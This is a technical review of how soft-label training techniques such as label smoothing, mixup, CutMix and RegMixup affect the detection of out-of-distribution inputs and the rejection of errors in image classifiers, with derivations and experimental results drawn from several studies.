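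The choice of score explains part of the conflict. Both 2019 experiments that favoured a mixing technique used the maximum softmax probability, and soft targets harm detection less with that score than with scores based on logits. The released ResNet-50s show the same pattern, with the newer version losing about 4 points by maximum softmax probability and 10 by maximum logit. But the use of softmax probability cannot explain why mixup did so badly on PyramidNet-200.

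Later evidence mostly shows that mixup worsens detection, though by a smaller amount. *RegMixup* (2022) reports a lower AUROC with plain mixup than with ordinary training in 11 of 12 CIFAR comparisons. Xiong's CIFAR-100 result was also a loss, so the small STL-10 gain looks like the exception, perhaps because a network with so few labelled images benefits more from extra ones.

The disagreement about CutMix is harder to settle. Xiong and colleagues tested CutMix alone only on ImageNet-200, and on CIFAR-100 they combined it with mixup. None of these studies repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with the original network, the softmax score and standard OOD images. For max logit, the ImageNet-200 result is the better guide because it comes from repeated runs on a common benchmark and holds at three strengths. It does not rule out a gain on CIFAR-100 with another score.

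### Open-set tests and the choice of baseline

Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024) also found that all these techniques help, in *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition*. They averaged the feature vectors of each known class and scored each picture by its distance from the nearest average. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones, AUROC rose from 65% without regularisation to 80% with label smoothing, 83% with mixup and 89% with CutMix.

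The score uses only features, so it avoids the logits, where Xiong and colleagues found most of the damage. The baseline is also unusually weak because it has no weight decay. Weight decay alone raised AUROC to 88%. In a single run of each combination, AUROC was 87% with weight decay, 89% with CutMix added, and 90% with label smoothing added as well. Most ordinary recipes include weight decay, and against a baseline that has it, CutMix adds about 2 points instead of 24.

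The same pattern appears with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones. The unregularised model scored 55%, barely above chance, while label smoothing, CutMix and weight decay all gave 73% or 74%, and mixup gave 69%. A network therefore needs some regularisation for its features to separate known from unknown classes, but these results don't show that a network with weight decay also needs soft targets.

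The exception was a dataset of aircraft, in which Rabin and colleagues treated 35 families of aeroplane as known and 35 as unknown. Label smoothing lowered AUROC from 65% to 57%, while mixup raised it slightly, to 68%. They call label smoothing's result the only failure, but their table shows that CutMix also lowered AUROC, to 61%. To explain CutMix's lower accuracy, rather than its lower AUROC, they suggest that a pasted patch may cover the part that identifies an aeroplane, such as an engine.

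Other evidence suggests that mixing can help when classes look alike. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) proposes blending training images with pictures from outside the known classes, and its experiments include ordinary mixing of training images alone as a control. Compared with a plain model and the softmax score, ordinary mixing led to somewhat better detection of fine-grained OOD inputs, which closely resemble the known classes, but rarely of coarse-grained ones. The gains were smaller than with outside pictures. This fits the torchvision releases, where detection of far-OOD images suffered most, but the scores and datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

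### Beyond image classification

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and the experiments on other kinds of data measured related properties instead of OOD detection. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained sentence classifiers on film reviews and on questions. They blended the numerical vectors that represent the words, because blending the words themselves would produce nonsense. Mixup improved calibration on all three datasets, but they did not test whether the classifiers could detect unfamiliar kinds of text.

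*Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) applies a mixing technique to network traffic. The technique improved the models' performance when the traffic changed after training, but sometimes lowered it on traffic like the training data. These results are for covariate shift, so they don't show whether mixing would make a traffic classifier better or worse at flagging new kinds of traffic.

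## How soft labels shrink the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Soft labels mainly harm detectors that use the logits, so the main explanation for the harm also concerns the logits. Algebra shows that soft targets stop the largest logit from growing and that shrinking all logits by the same fraction does not harm detection. Detection suffers if the logits of ID inputs shrink by a larger fraction than those of OOD inputs, and the evidence that they do comes mainly from measurement.

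### How a soft target restrains the largest logit

When the targets add up to 1, inserting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$L = -\sum_{k} y_k v_k + \log \sum_{j} e^{v_j}$$

and the gradient with respect to a single logit is the predicted probability minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = p_k - y_k$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a logit rises while the probability of its class is below the target and falls once it is above. Suppose a ten-class classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct class of a training image. With a one-hot label, the target for that class is 1, so the gradient is −0.05 and the logit keeps rising. With label smoothing at strength 0.1, the target is 0.91, so the gradient is +0.04 and the logit falls.

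The push on the logits vanishes when the probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so targets of 0.91 and 0.01 correspond to a gap of $\ln(0.91/0.01) = \ln 91$, about 4.5, between the correct class and each of the others. With a one-hot target, the gap keeps growing at a slowing rate, because no finite gap brings a probability to exactly zero. At a gap of 4.5 the upward push on the correct logit is still about 0.09, and at a gap of 10 it is 0.0004. In practice, weight decay and the end of training stop the growth. Smoothing of the same strength allows a larger gap when there are more classes, and for ImageNet's thousand classes the limit is $\ln 9001$, about 9.1.

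The max logit score depends on the average of the logits as well as the gaps between them, but training leaves little room for their average to vary. The probabilities and the targets both add up to 1, so the loss gradients with respect to an image's logits add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the final layer's weights over the classes, and weight decay shrinks the sum left by random initialization. Xia and colleagues measured an average logit of about 0.003 on ImageNet photographs for a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing. If the average is zero, a limit on the gap also limits the largest logit. In the ten-class example, a gap of 4.5 puts the top logit at about 4.1 and the others at −0.45.

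Mixup instead limits the gap between the logits of the two classes it blends. For a blend with targets of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the loss is lowest when these two logits differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, while the gap to the other eight classes has no limit. This applies to the blended picture, so the logits of an ordinary cat photograph shrink only if the network carries over what it learned from the blends.

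Xiong and colleagues state the first premise as their Proposition 4.1. They compare one step of gradient descent with and without the soft target, and look at how much the largest logit, that of class $i^*$, increases:

$$\Delta v_{i^*} - \Delta v^{\text{aug}}_{i^*} \;\propto\; \frac{\partial L^{\text{aug}}}{\partial v_{i^*}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{i^*}} \;\ge\; 0$$

Here "aug" stands for label smoothing or mixup. The middle expression equals the hard target minus the soft one, by the gradient formula. This difference is 0.09 for label smoothing in the ten-class example and 0.3 for the blend of cat and dog.

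The inequality holds only for training images that the classifier gets right, a condition the proposition leaves out. These images are the large majority late in training. When the classifier gets an image wrong, its largest logit belongs to a wrong class. Smoothing raises the target for that class from 0 to 0.01, so the difference is −0.01 and smoothing very slightly favours the mistaken logit. The proposition is also looser for mixup than for label smoothing, because it compares the two losses at the same logits, even though the classifier computes the logits for each loss from a different image.

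### When smaller logits do harm

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering every max logit by the same amount or the same fraction does not change it. Xiong and colleagues make this point and give the missing condition in their Proposition 4.2.

Let $s_i$ and $s_o$ be the largest logits of an ID input and an OOD input under plain training, and let $r_i$ and $r_o$ be the fractions by which the soft target reduces them. The ID input still scores at least as high as the OOD input if

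$$(1-r_i)\,s_i \ge (1-r_o)\,s_o ,$$

which is the same as

$$\left(1 - \frac{r_i - r_o}{1 - r_o}\right) s_i \ge s_o .$$

The fraction $(r_i - r_o)/(1 - r_o)$ is how much the ID logit is effectively lowered relative to the OOD logit. If ID logits shrink by a larger fraction than OOD logits, this value is positive, so some correctly ordered pairs can become misordered, but no misordered pair can be corrected. Under the proposition, AUROC therefore cannot rise in this case, and the drop in AUROC grows with this value. The proposition assumes that the ID logit isn't negative, because shrinking a negative logit raises it. For example, a 40% reduction would raise a logit of −5 to −3.

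In a hypothetical example, an ID image has a largest logit of 20 and an OOD image has one of 15. Training with soft targets shrinks the ID logit by 40%, to 12, and the OOD logit by 15%, to 12.75, so the OOD image now has the larger logit. With these reductions, an OOD image overtakes an ID image if its original logit was more than about 71% (0.60/0.85) of the ID image's. An OOD image that started at 10 would end at 8.5 and stay below the ID image.

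Xiong and colleagues measured the shrinkage in their ImageNet-200 models. Label smoothing and mixup both lowered the largest logit, and by a larger fraction on ID images than on OOD images. Random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed the largest logit. This fits the argument well, since the techniques that shrink the logits unevenly are the ones that lower AUROC. Xiong and colleagues present the results as a bar chart without exact values.

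The chart doesn't quite prove the argument, however. Suppose a training technique halved every image's largest logit and added 5. A logit of 20 would become 15, a reduction of 25%, and a logit of 15 would become 12.5, a reduction of 17%. ID images usually have larger logits, so on average they would shrink by a larger fraction, but every pair of images would keep its order. Proposition 4.2 relates the size of the loss to two fixed fractions, whereas here the fraction depends on the logit. Detection suffers only if an ID image loses more than an OOD image that started at about the same level. The fall in AUROC implies that this happened, but the chart cannot show how much of the measured shrinkage was harmful.

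The results for stronger smoothing also suggest that the size of the logits does not determine how well detection works. On ImageNet-200, raising the smoothing strength from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the limit on the logit gap from 7.5 to 5.3, yet detection was slightly better at 0.5. This fits Proposition 4.2, which implies that further shrinkage does not harm detection when ID and OOD images share it.

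### Why some logits shrink more than others

Xia and colleagues derived an uneven effect from the loss itself, though for selective classification, the task of rejecting probable mistakes on familiar inputs. Their derivation replaces the label of an image with the true probabilities of the classes. For a blurred photograph that could show a wolf or a husky, these might be 0.6 and 0.4. Writing $q_k$ for the true probability of class $k$, the gradient is $p_k - q_k$ in ordinary training. With label smoothing it is

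$$p_k - \left[(1-\alpha)\,q_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}\right].$$

Subtracting the ordinary gradient from the smoothed one leaves the part that smoothing adds, which Xia and colleagues call the suppression gradient:

$$\alpha\left(q_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The true probability of the predicted class is the probability that the prediction is correct, $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. The suppression of its logit is therefore

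$$\alpha\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With a smoothing strength of 0.1 and a thousand classes, label smoothing's downward push on the top logit is about 0.095 for a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance, so it is more than twice as strong for the more reliable prediction.

The formula no longer contains the classifier's own probability $p_k$. Suppose the classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.8 on two images, and that the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong on one image and a 60% chance on the other. Smoothing lowers the top logit more for the more reliable answer, so the less reliable one now ranks higher. The effect is starker with actual one-hot labels instead of true probabilities, where the suppression is 0.0999 when the prediction is right and −0.0001 when it is wrong.

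Smoothing damages the ranking of a classifier's answers because real classifiers fit some images much better than others, so answers with the same confidence have different chances of being right. A classifier that reproduced its targets exactly would rank its answers just as before, since smoothing keeps the targets in order. For example, it turns a true probability of 0.95 into 0.855 and one of 0.40 into 0.360.

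### Experiments on photographs and street scenes

Xia and colleagues trained networks from scratch and varied only the strength of label smoothing. They left out mixup and CutMix because these also alter the labels. On ImageNet they used a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, with random cropping and flipping as the only augmentations. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, they trained a network that assigns a class to every pixel. In each case they used the maximum softmax probability to decide which answers to accept.

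When the system accepted every answer, label smoothing could reduce the error rate slightly. As the system became more selective, the smoothed models did worse than the plain model, and stronger smoothing made them worse still. The gap was widest at the strictest error limits. When at most 1% of the accepted ImageNet answers could be wrong, all the smoothed models had to reject nearly everything. In one Cityscapes scene, both the plain model and a smoothed model mistook part of a pavement for road. The plain model gave those pixels low confidence, but the smoothed model ranked them among its most confident predictions.

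Xia and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by grouping the ResNet-50's answers by softmax probability and comparing the largest logits within each group. Right and wrong answers had similar largest logits in the plain model, but in the smoothed model the wrong answers had higher ones, as the formula predicts if smoothing suppresses the logits of correct answers more. These measurements used images the network had not trained on, so the effect extends beyond the training images that the formula describes.

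The derivation depends only on the loss, so it should apply to other kinds of data and network. Smoothing also worsened the rejection of errors in small experiments on film reviews and on tables of bank and shopping data. The effect was weaker on the tables. Xia and colleagues suggest that such data are easier to learn, so the fit is less uneven and the suppression has less effect.

### Normalising the logits after training

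If smoothing leaves a trace in the largest logits of wrong answers, a detector can use the trace to correct the ranking. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, proposed a correction of this kind before its connection with label smoothing was clear. They subtract the average logit $\mu$ from each logit, divide by the overall size of the result, and take the largest value as the score:

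$$S(x) = \frac{\max_k v_k - \mu}{\left(\sum_{k} |v_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The exponent $p$ was chosen using held-out labelled images, and fewer than 500 were enough for nearly the best result on ImageNet. The classifier itself does not change.

Cattelan and Silva tested the normalised-logit score on 84 trained ImageNet classifiers. It clearly improved the rejection of errors in 58 of them, and they recommend keeping the softmax probability for the other 26. The most extreme case was EfficientNet-V2-XL, a very accurate network whose error rate with the softmax probability stayed above 5% however many images it rejected. With normalised logits, it could classify 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, did slightly worse with normalised logits than with the softmax probability.

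They also tested a ResNet-50 on altered photographs. Its accuracy of 80.84% suggests that it is the newer torchvision release, whose OOD detection fell sharply. On moderately corrupted images, they set the threshold so that accuracy on the accepted images matched the original accuracy. They could then accept 52.3% of the images using the softmax probability and 58.6% using the normalised logit.

Cattelan and Silva suspected that some networks gained so much from normalisation because they had been trained with label smoothing or mixup. Xia and colleagues found evidence for this in the case of label smoothing. Many of the networks that were bad at rejecting errors, including EfficientNet-V2, had been trained with it. In their own experiments, normalisation brought the smoothed models close to those trained without smoothing, which it barely helped.

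An example with invented logits shows why. A thousand-class classifier gives two images the same top softmax probability, 0.68. The two largest logits are 8 and 6 for the first image, and 10 and 9.14 for the second. The remaining logits are near zero for both. With $p = 5$, the normalised scores are 0.96 and 0.91. The second image scores lower despite its higher top logit because its runner-up is stronger. In a smoothed model, wrong answers have higher top logits than right answers of equal probability, so normalisation moves them down the ranking. In a plain model, the top logit doesn't help identify wrong answers once the probability is known, so normalisation has nothing to correct.

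Xia and colleagues explain the effect somewhat differently. They prove that, for positive logits, adding the same amount to every logit lowers the normalised score but leaves the softmax probability unchanged. The proof applies to the score without the average subtracted, because subtracting it would cancel any uniform addition. They therefore add that, in practice, a few large logits dominate both scores. When those few rise together and the hundreds of small ones stay the same, subtracting the average cancels very little of the rise, as in the example.

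It is less clear whether normalisation after training would also repair OOD detection, and Xia and colleagues leave the question to later work. The normalised score does not depend on the overall size of the logits. An ID photograph with leading logits of 10 and 5 and an OOD photograph with 4 and 2 would get the same score if all their other logits were near zero, whereas the max logit score separates them easily. Normalisation could therefore undo some of the damage from smoothing but also remove the difference in size that logit-based detectors use.

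### From misclassified inputs to unfamiliar ones

The suppression formula seems to extend naturally to OOD inputs. The classifier is always wrong on them, so one might set $P_{\text{error}}$ to 1. The suppression would then be −0.0001, compared with 0.095 for a typical ID image, and ID logits would shrink more, as the third premise requires.

The step isn't valid as it stands, because the formula gives the gradient on a training image and OOD inputs are not training images. Their logits change only because training changes the weights that the network applies to every input.

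The final layer shows what follows from that. A training step on an image with features $f'$ changes the weights of class $k$ by an amount proportional to $-(p_k - y_k)\,f'$. Apart from the bias, the logit of any other input with features $f$ then changes in proportion to

$$-(p_k - y_k)\; f' \cdot f .$$

New images of a known class have features much like those of the training images, so most of the change that soft labels make to the model's outputs on training images carries over to them. Less of it carries over to OOD inputs, whose features usually overlap less with the training features.

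This explains why ID logits drop more in absolute terms, but the premise concerns the fraction by which logits drop. The pushes that raise a logit carry over to other inputs in the same proportion as the suppression does, which is also why OOD logits tend to be lower to begin with. If smoothing reduced the total push from every training image by 40% and left the features unchanged, the logits of all inputs, familiar or not, would shrink by about 40%, and detection would be as good as before. The fractions can differ only if smoothing acts more strongly on some training images than on others, or if it alters the features.

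According to Xia and colleagues' formula, soft labels suppress the logits of clear training images more than those of doubtful ones. If OOD inputs resemble the doubtful images more than the clear ones, they would keep a larger share of their logits. That would complete the explanation, but it is a conjecture. Soft labels may also change the features, since the gradient $p - y$ passes back through the final layer into the feature extractor. Detection with nearest-neighbour scores gets only slightly worse, which suggests that this contribution is modest.

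The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Xia and colleagues. They mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same classes from a dataset called ImageNet-Sketch, and accepted the tenth of all these images with the highest softmax probability. The figures are for the ResNet-50:

| Smoothing strength | Drawings accepted | Errors among them | Photographs accepted | Errors among them |
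|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 74 | 7,940 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 | 7,422 | 174 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 | 6,808 | 225 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 | 6,726 | 258 |

The share of drawings among the accepted images doubled, from 13% without smoothing to 26% with the strongest smoothing. The classifier never trained on drawings, so smoothing evidently moved unfamiliar-looking inputs up the ranking relative to familiar ones. The trend was weaker in the transformer. However, the drawings belong to known classes, so the experiment tested covariate shift. The result makes a similar effect on OOD inputs more plausible, but the experiment did not test for one.

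There is also a reason in principle to be careful about the step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, compared the best possible rules for the two tasks. To catch errors, a system should accept an answer if the most probable class is probable enough:

$$\max_k P(k \mid x) \ge 1 - c ,$$

where $c$ is the cost of rejecting an input relative to the cost of an error. To catch OOD inputs, it should accept an input if it is sufficiently more typical of ID data than of OOD data:

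$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of ID inputs in use.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference between detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs with two bell-shaped classes on a line. If the classes have centres at −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, an input at 0 is equally likely to belong to either, so an error detector should reject it. An input at 8 almost certainly belongs to the right-hand class if it belongs to either, so an error detector accepts it. But that class produces inputs near 8 about 66 million times less often than inputs near its centre, so an OOD detector should normally reject it. The two detectors agree only on some inputs, such as OOD inputs that fall between the classes.

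Their experiments showed the same disagreement in trained networks. The table gives the AUROC for telling a 110-layer ResNet's right answers from its wrong ones. All rows use the softmax probability except the last, which uses the max logit score on the plain model.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.13 | 84.91 |
| Label smoothing | 81.41 | 82.40 |
| Mixup | 86.21 | 84.60 |
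| LogitNorm | 88.82 | 79.56 |
| Plain, max logit | 85.00 | 77.73 |

LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training, is used because it improves OOD detection, but here it lowered error detection on CIFAR-100 by more than five points. Zhu and colleagues explain that methods which separate ID from OOD inputs tend to squeeze the ID scores together, so the scores for right and wrong answers overlap more.

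Label smoothing nevertheless seems to affect error detection and OOD detection similarly. It lowered error detection by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100, and Xiong and colleagues likewise found a larger loss in OOD detection on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. The mixup results don't show this pattern. Mixup barely affected error detection on CIFAR-100, whereas mixup with CutMix lowered OOD detection there by about five points. The two studies used different networks and scores, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support extending the error-detection argument to mixup.

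Detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs don't have to conflict. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks towards flat minima, weight settings where small changes hardly affect the loss, and report that this improved error detection and gave strong OOD detection. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats the two abilities as complementary parts of a classifier's reliability that should be assessed together. Xia and colleagues' results make the third premise credible for label smoothing, but a technique can also improve one ability at the expense of the other, so their results cannot replace a measurement on OOD inputs, which Xiong and colleagues provide.

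### Label smoothing as outlier training

Lee and Cheon's *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* gives an older explanation that does not involve misclassified inputs. It starts from outlier exposure, a method for improving detection that fine-tunes a classifier on OOD images with a uniform target, so that the classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes when an input is unfamiliar.

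The loss for label smoothing contains the same ingredient. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so with $u$ for the uniform target it splits into two parts:

$$L(y^{\text{smooth}}, p) = (1-\alpha)\,L(y, p) + \alpha\,L(u, p)$$

The term with weight $\alpha$ is the same loss that outlier exposure applies to outliers, but here it applies to ID images. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, a tenth of the loss trains the classifier to treat familiar images as it should treat unfamiliar ones. This narrows the difference that a detector relies on, and a larger $\alpha$ narrows it further. This explanation accounts for Lee and Cheon's own results at larger $\alpha$ but fits the results on ImageNet-200 less well.

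Lee and Cheon also describe label smoothing as a special case of knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" network assigns to the training images. Label smoothing corresponds to a teacher that gives every familiar image uniform probabilities, as if it had learned to treat them all as outliers. If so, a better teacher should produce soft labels that don't harm the detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

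In one test, the teacher had undergone outlier exposure on Tiny ImageNet pictures. The student trained only on ID images, with the teacher's probabilities as part of the target, yet it detected OOD images about as well as the teacher did. On house numbers, AUROC was 94.19% for the teacher and 94.50% for the student, and on handwritten digits it was 84.28% and 90.95%. A student with a different architecture, half the size of the teacher, did equally well. The student also regained the accuracy lost through outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 76.63% to 75.58%, while the student reached 76.80%.

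Soft labels therefore don't always harm detection, even though a teacher's labels also limit the logit gap. Label smoothing sets the same limit for every training image and treats all wrong classes alike. A teacher's probabilities vary by image, so a clear photograph can keep a nearly one-hot target while an ambiguous one gets a softer target. This agrees with the premise that smaller logits are harmless in themselves and that the harm depends on how much they shrink for different inputs. Lee and Cheon did not find a way to produce such labels without a teacher that had already seen outliers.

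## What training on blended images does to the space between classes

Label smoothing changes only the targets, while mixup also trains the network on images that belong to no single class. For example, a half-and-half blend of a cat and a dog has a target split evenly between the two classes. If unfamiliar inputs also tend to fall between the known classes, the network should make low-confidence predictions on them too, which should make them easier to detect.

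Thulasidasan and colleagues argued roughly that one-hot labels let a network switch abruptly from near certainty about one class to near certainty about the next, because every training label assigns full probability to a single class. Training on blended images makes the transition gradual. Their mixup network gave clearly lower top probabilities than the plain one on ImageNet pictures of unseen classes. But low confidence on unfamiliar inputs helps a detector only if confidence stays higher on familiar ones.

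### Two classes on a line

Suppose an image is a single number, all training images of class A lie at −1, and all those of class B lie at +1. A blend with weight $\lambda$ on B lies at $x = 2\lambda - 1$ and has a target of $\lambda$ for B. Between the two classes, mixup therefore trains the probability

$$p_B(x) = \frac{1+x}{2}, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1 .$$

The mixing strength determines how often training samples each point, but not the target there. The table compares the top probabilities under mixup with those of a plain classifier whose logits for B and A differ by $10x$. The last row is an unfamiliar input off the line, and its value of 0.95 is assumed.

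| Input | Plain | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, at 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar, at 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Familiar (class B), at 0.8 | 0.9997 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar, off the line | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both classifiers give the input at 0 a top probability of 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes, so a detector flags it with either one. Between −1 and +1, both top probabilities rise steadily with distance from 0, so the classifiers rank the inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. Mixup could improve detection here only if the plain network's confidence varied irregularly between the classes, which can happen in a deep network.

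With mixup, confidence on the familiar input at 0.8 drops from near certainty to 0.9, below the confidence on the unfamiliar input off the line. The plain classifier ranked the two correctly. Mixup's loss doesn't include inputs off the line or beyond its ends, so confidence on them need not fall when confidence on familiar inputs does.

A CIFAR picture is 3,072 numbers, and the line segments between pairs of training pictures fill almost none of the space of possible pictures. A photograph of a new class is practically never an exact blend of two training photographs, so mixup can help detect it only if the uncertainty the network learns on blends carries over to such photographs.

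Thulasidasan and colleagues tested networks trained on STL-10 on images further from the training data, which they made by adding random patterns of increasing strength to pictures. As the patterns got stronger, the plain network's confidence first fell and then rose. The mixup network's confidence declined more gradually, much as its accuracy did. At a very strong perturbation, the mixup network still classified about 25% of the pictures correctly, while the plain network did no better than chance (10%).

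This result favours mixup, but such heavily altered pictures are close to noise, and the 2019 experiments with mixup gave opposite results on noise.

Mixup can also lower a network's confidence on real images. If three classes lie at −1, 0 and +1, an even blend of the outer two lands at 0, among the real images of the middle class, but its target assigns that class zero probability. Researchers call this manifold intrusion. Thulasidasan and colleagues say it is more likely with strong mixing, and they link it to networks whose confidence on familiar images is too low.

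In their calibration results, for example, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 96% accuracy with mixup at strengths of both 0.4 and 1, but the average gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 percentage points to 10. They attribute the larger gap to underconfidence, which would put the average top probability on familiar test images near 86%.

### Where blends score between familiar and unfamiliar images

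Xiong and colleagues compared the largest logits of blended images with those of ID and OOD images. They blended ID images in different proportions and computed one AUROC for separating ID images from blends and another for separating blends from OOD images. They give the results as curves, without exact values.

As the second image's weight rises from 0 to one half, ID images become easier to separate from the blends, and the blends become harder to separate from OOD images. A roughly even blend can therefore stand in for an unfamiliar input. This supports part of the case for mixup, at least for the largest logit.

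Training on blends seems to make ID images and blends harder to separate, but the description of this result is confusing. Xiong and colleagues report that mixup lowers the AUROC between blends and OOD images at every blending weight, yet they conclude from this that ID images and blends are less separable, which is a different comparison. At a weight of 0, a blend is just the original image, so a lower AUROC there only repeats the finding that mixup harms detection.

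A lower AUROC between blends and OOD images is not harmful in itself. Xiong and colleagues count it as an advantage of AugRevise, their own training method, because it makes blends better stand-ins for OOD images. The harm depends on whether ID images still score above the blends. If they don't, and strong blends score like OOD images, the scores of ID and OOD images will probably overlap too. This isn't certain, because two groups of images that can't be separated from each other can still differ in how well they separate from a third.

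The mixup target gives a reason to expect such an overlap. Suppose a model has ten classes and its logits average zero. If it gives a clean image a probability of 0.98 for its class and spreads the rest evenly, the largest logit is 5.5. If it gives a half-and-half blend 0.49 for each of its two classes and again spreads the rest evenly, the largest logit is 4.2. The top probability halves, but the top logit falls by less than a quarter, because the target still assigns no probability to the other eight classes and training pushes the logits of both blended classes well above theirs.

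If the network averaged the logits of two such clean images, the blend's largest logit would be only 2.4. Training on blends can therefore bring their logits closer to those of familiar images while making the probabilities less certain. If the network gave all ten classes equal probability, the largest logit would be 0, but mixup never trains that response because its targets divide the probability between two classes at most.

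### The blended image and its soft label

Mixup changes the image and the label together, so its effect on detection could come from either change. A full test would compare clean and blended images, each with hard and soft labels. Plain training, label smoothing and mixup cover all of these combinations except blended images with hard labels.

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks on blended images, giving each blend the one-hot label of whichever image had the larger weight. Calibration did not improve as it did with full mixup, so the researchers concluded that soft labels contribute to that improvement. They did not test how well these networks detected OOD inputs, and neither Xiong and colleagues nor *RegMixup* reports such a test. These experiments therefore don't separate the blended image's effect on detection from that of its soft label.

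Even the missing test would not cleanly separate the two effects. On the line, labelling each blend with the nearer class trains the model to give B a probability of 1 everywhere to the right of 0. An unfamiliar input at 0.2 would then get a probability near 1 for B, so any harm to detection might come from the misleading hard label rather than from the blended picture. Label smoothing is also an imperfect comparison, because it spreads probability over all classes, while mixup spreads it over the two in the picture.

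The indirect evidence points more to the labels than to the blended images as the cause of worse detection. Label smoothing lowers detection without blending any images, as expected from its suppression of large logits. Blended images can improve detection when they are used as artificial OOD data. In *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments*, Choi and Na (2023) blend several training images for this purpose and report better detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning an existing classifier for one epoch.

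Where in the network the blending happens also matters. Each pixel in a blend of two pictures lies between the corresponding pixels of the originals, but the blend's features may not lie between the originals' features. *Teach me how to Interpolate a Myriad of Embeddings* (2022) proposes blending the feature vectors instead. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, this detected Tiny ImageNet pictures and two collections of scenes much better than earlier kinds of mixup did, although some variants were only slightly more accurate. The comparison favours blending features over blending pixels, but it does not separate the effect of the blend from the effect of its soft label.

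### The diagnosis behind RegMixup

In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues attribute mixup's poor detection of out-of-distribution inputs to high uncertainty on nearly all inputs, including familiar ones. They argue that strong blends look unlike test images and tend to reduce accuracy, so practitioners who tune for accuracy usually choose weak mixing. In their own search, they selected a mixing strength of 0.3 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.1 for ImageNet.

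At a mixup strength of 0.3, the weaker image has an average weight of only about 13%. Most blends therefore look like ordinary pictures, but their targets are soft, and the network never trains on a completely unblended picture. According to Pinto and colleagues, it learns to give its top class less than full probability on every input, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart.

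They overstate the point slightly. At this strength, more than a quarter of the draws give one image over 99% of the weight, so the network still trains on many almost clean images with almost one-hot targets. About a tenth of CIFAR-10 pairs also come from the same class and keep a one-hot target.

They measured uncertainty by entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k ,$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability, 0.69 for an even split between two classes and 2.30 for an even split among ten. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10. They then took 1,000 pairs of images from different classes and made 20 evenly spaced blends of each pair.

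The plain network had low entropy throughout, even where a blend contained much of both images. It switched abruptly between classes, which mixup should prevent. Mixup raised entropy between the classes, but it also raised entropy near the ends, where the blends were almost clean. The experiment therefore supports both the case for mixup and the objection to it.

Pinto and colleagues' calibration settings suggest that the problem is worse on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. They divided each network's logits by a temperature chosen to make its probabilities as well calibrated as possible. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, so a network that needs one was underconfident. The best temperatures for mixup were 0.73 and 0.82 on CIFAR-10, but 1.09 and 1.21 on CIFAR-100, where the mixup networks were still overconfident. Mixup nevertheless lowered AUROC in five of six comparisons on CIFAR-100.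 The average loss was 2.0 points, compared with 4.6 on CIFAR-10.

Detection can therefore get worse without underconfidence, although it worsens more where underconfidence occurs. High entropy on familiar images does not lower AUROC unless it rises into the range of unfamiliar images, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

### A loss with clean and blended images

RegMixup, the technique that Pinto and colleagues propose, keeps the blends and adds the clean images back. With $L(y, p)$ for cross-entropy, its loss is

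$$L_{\text{reg}} = L\big(y,\, p(x)\big) + \eta\, L\big(y^{\text{mix}},\, p(x^{\text{mix}})\big).$$

At each training step, the program draws one blending coefficient for the batch, blends every image with another from the same batch, and adds the losses on the clean and blended images. Pinto and colleagues weight the two losses equally ($\eta = 1$) and report that the exact value of $\eta$ makes little difference. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as plain training, compared with 1.2 times for mixup. Running the trained network takes no extra compute.

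Once the loss includes clean images, tuning for accuracy favours much stronger mixing, with a chosen strength of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At a strength of 20, about four in five blends give each image between 40% and 60% of the weight. Strong blends with nearly even targets serve as substitutes for unfamiliar inputs on which the network should be unsure.

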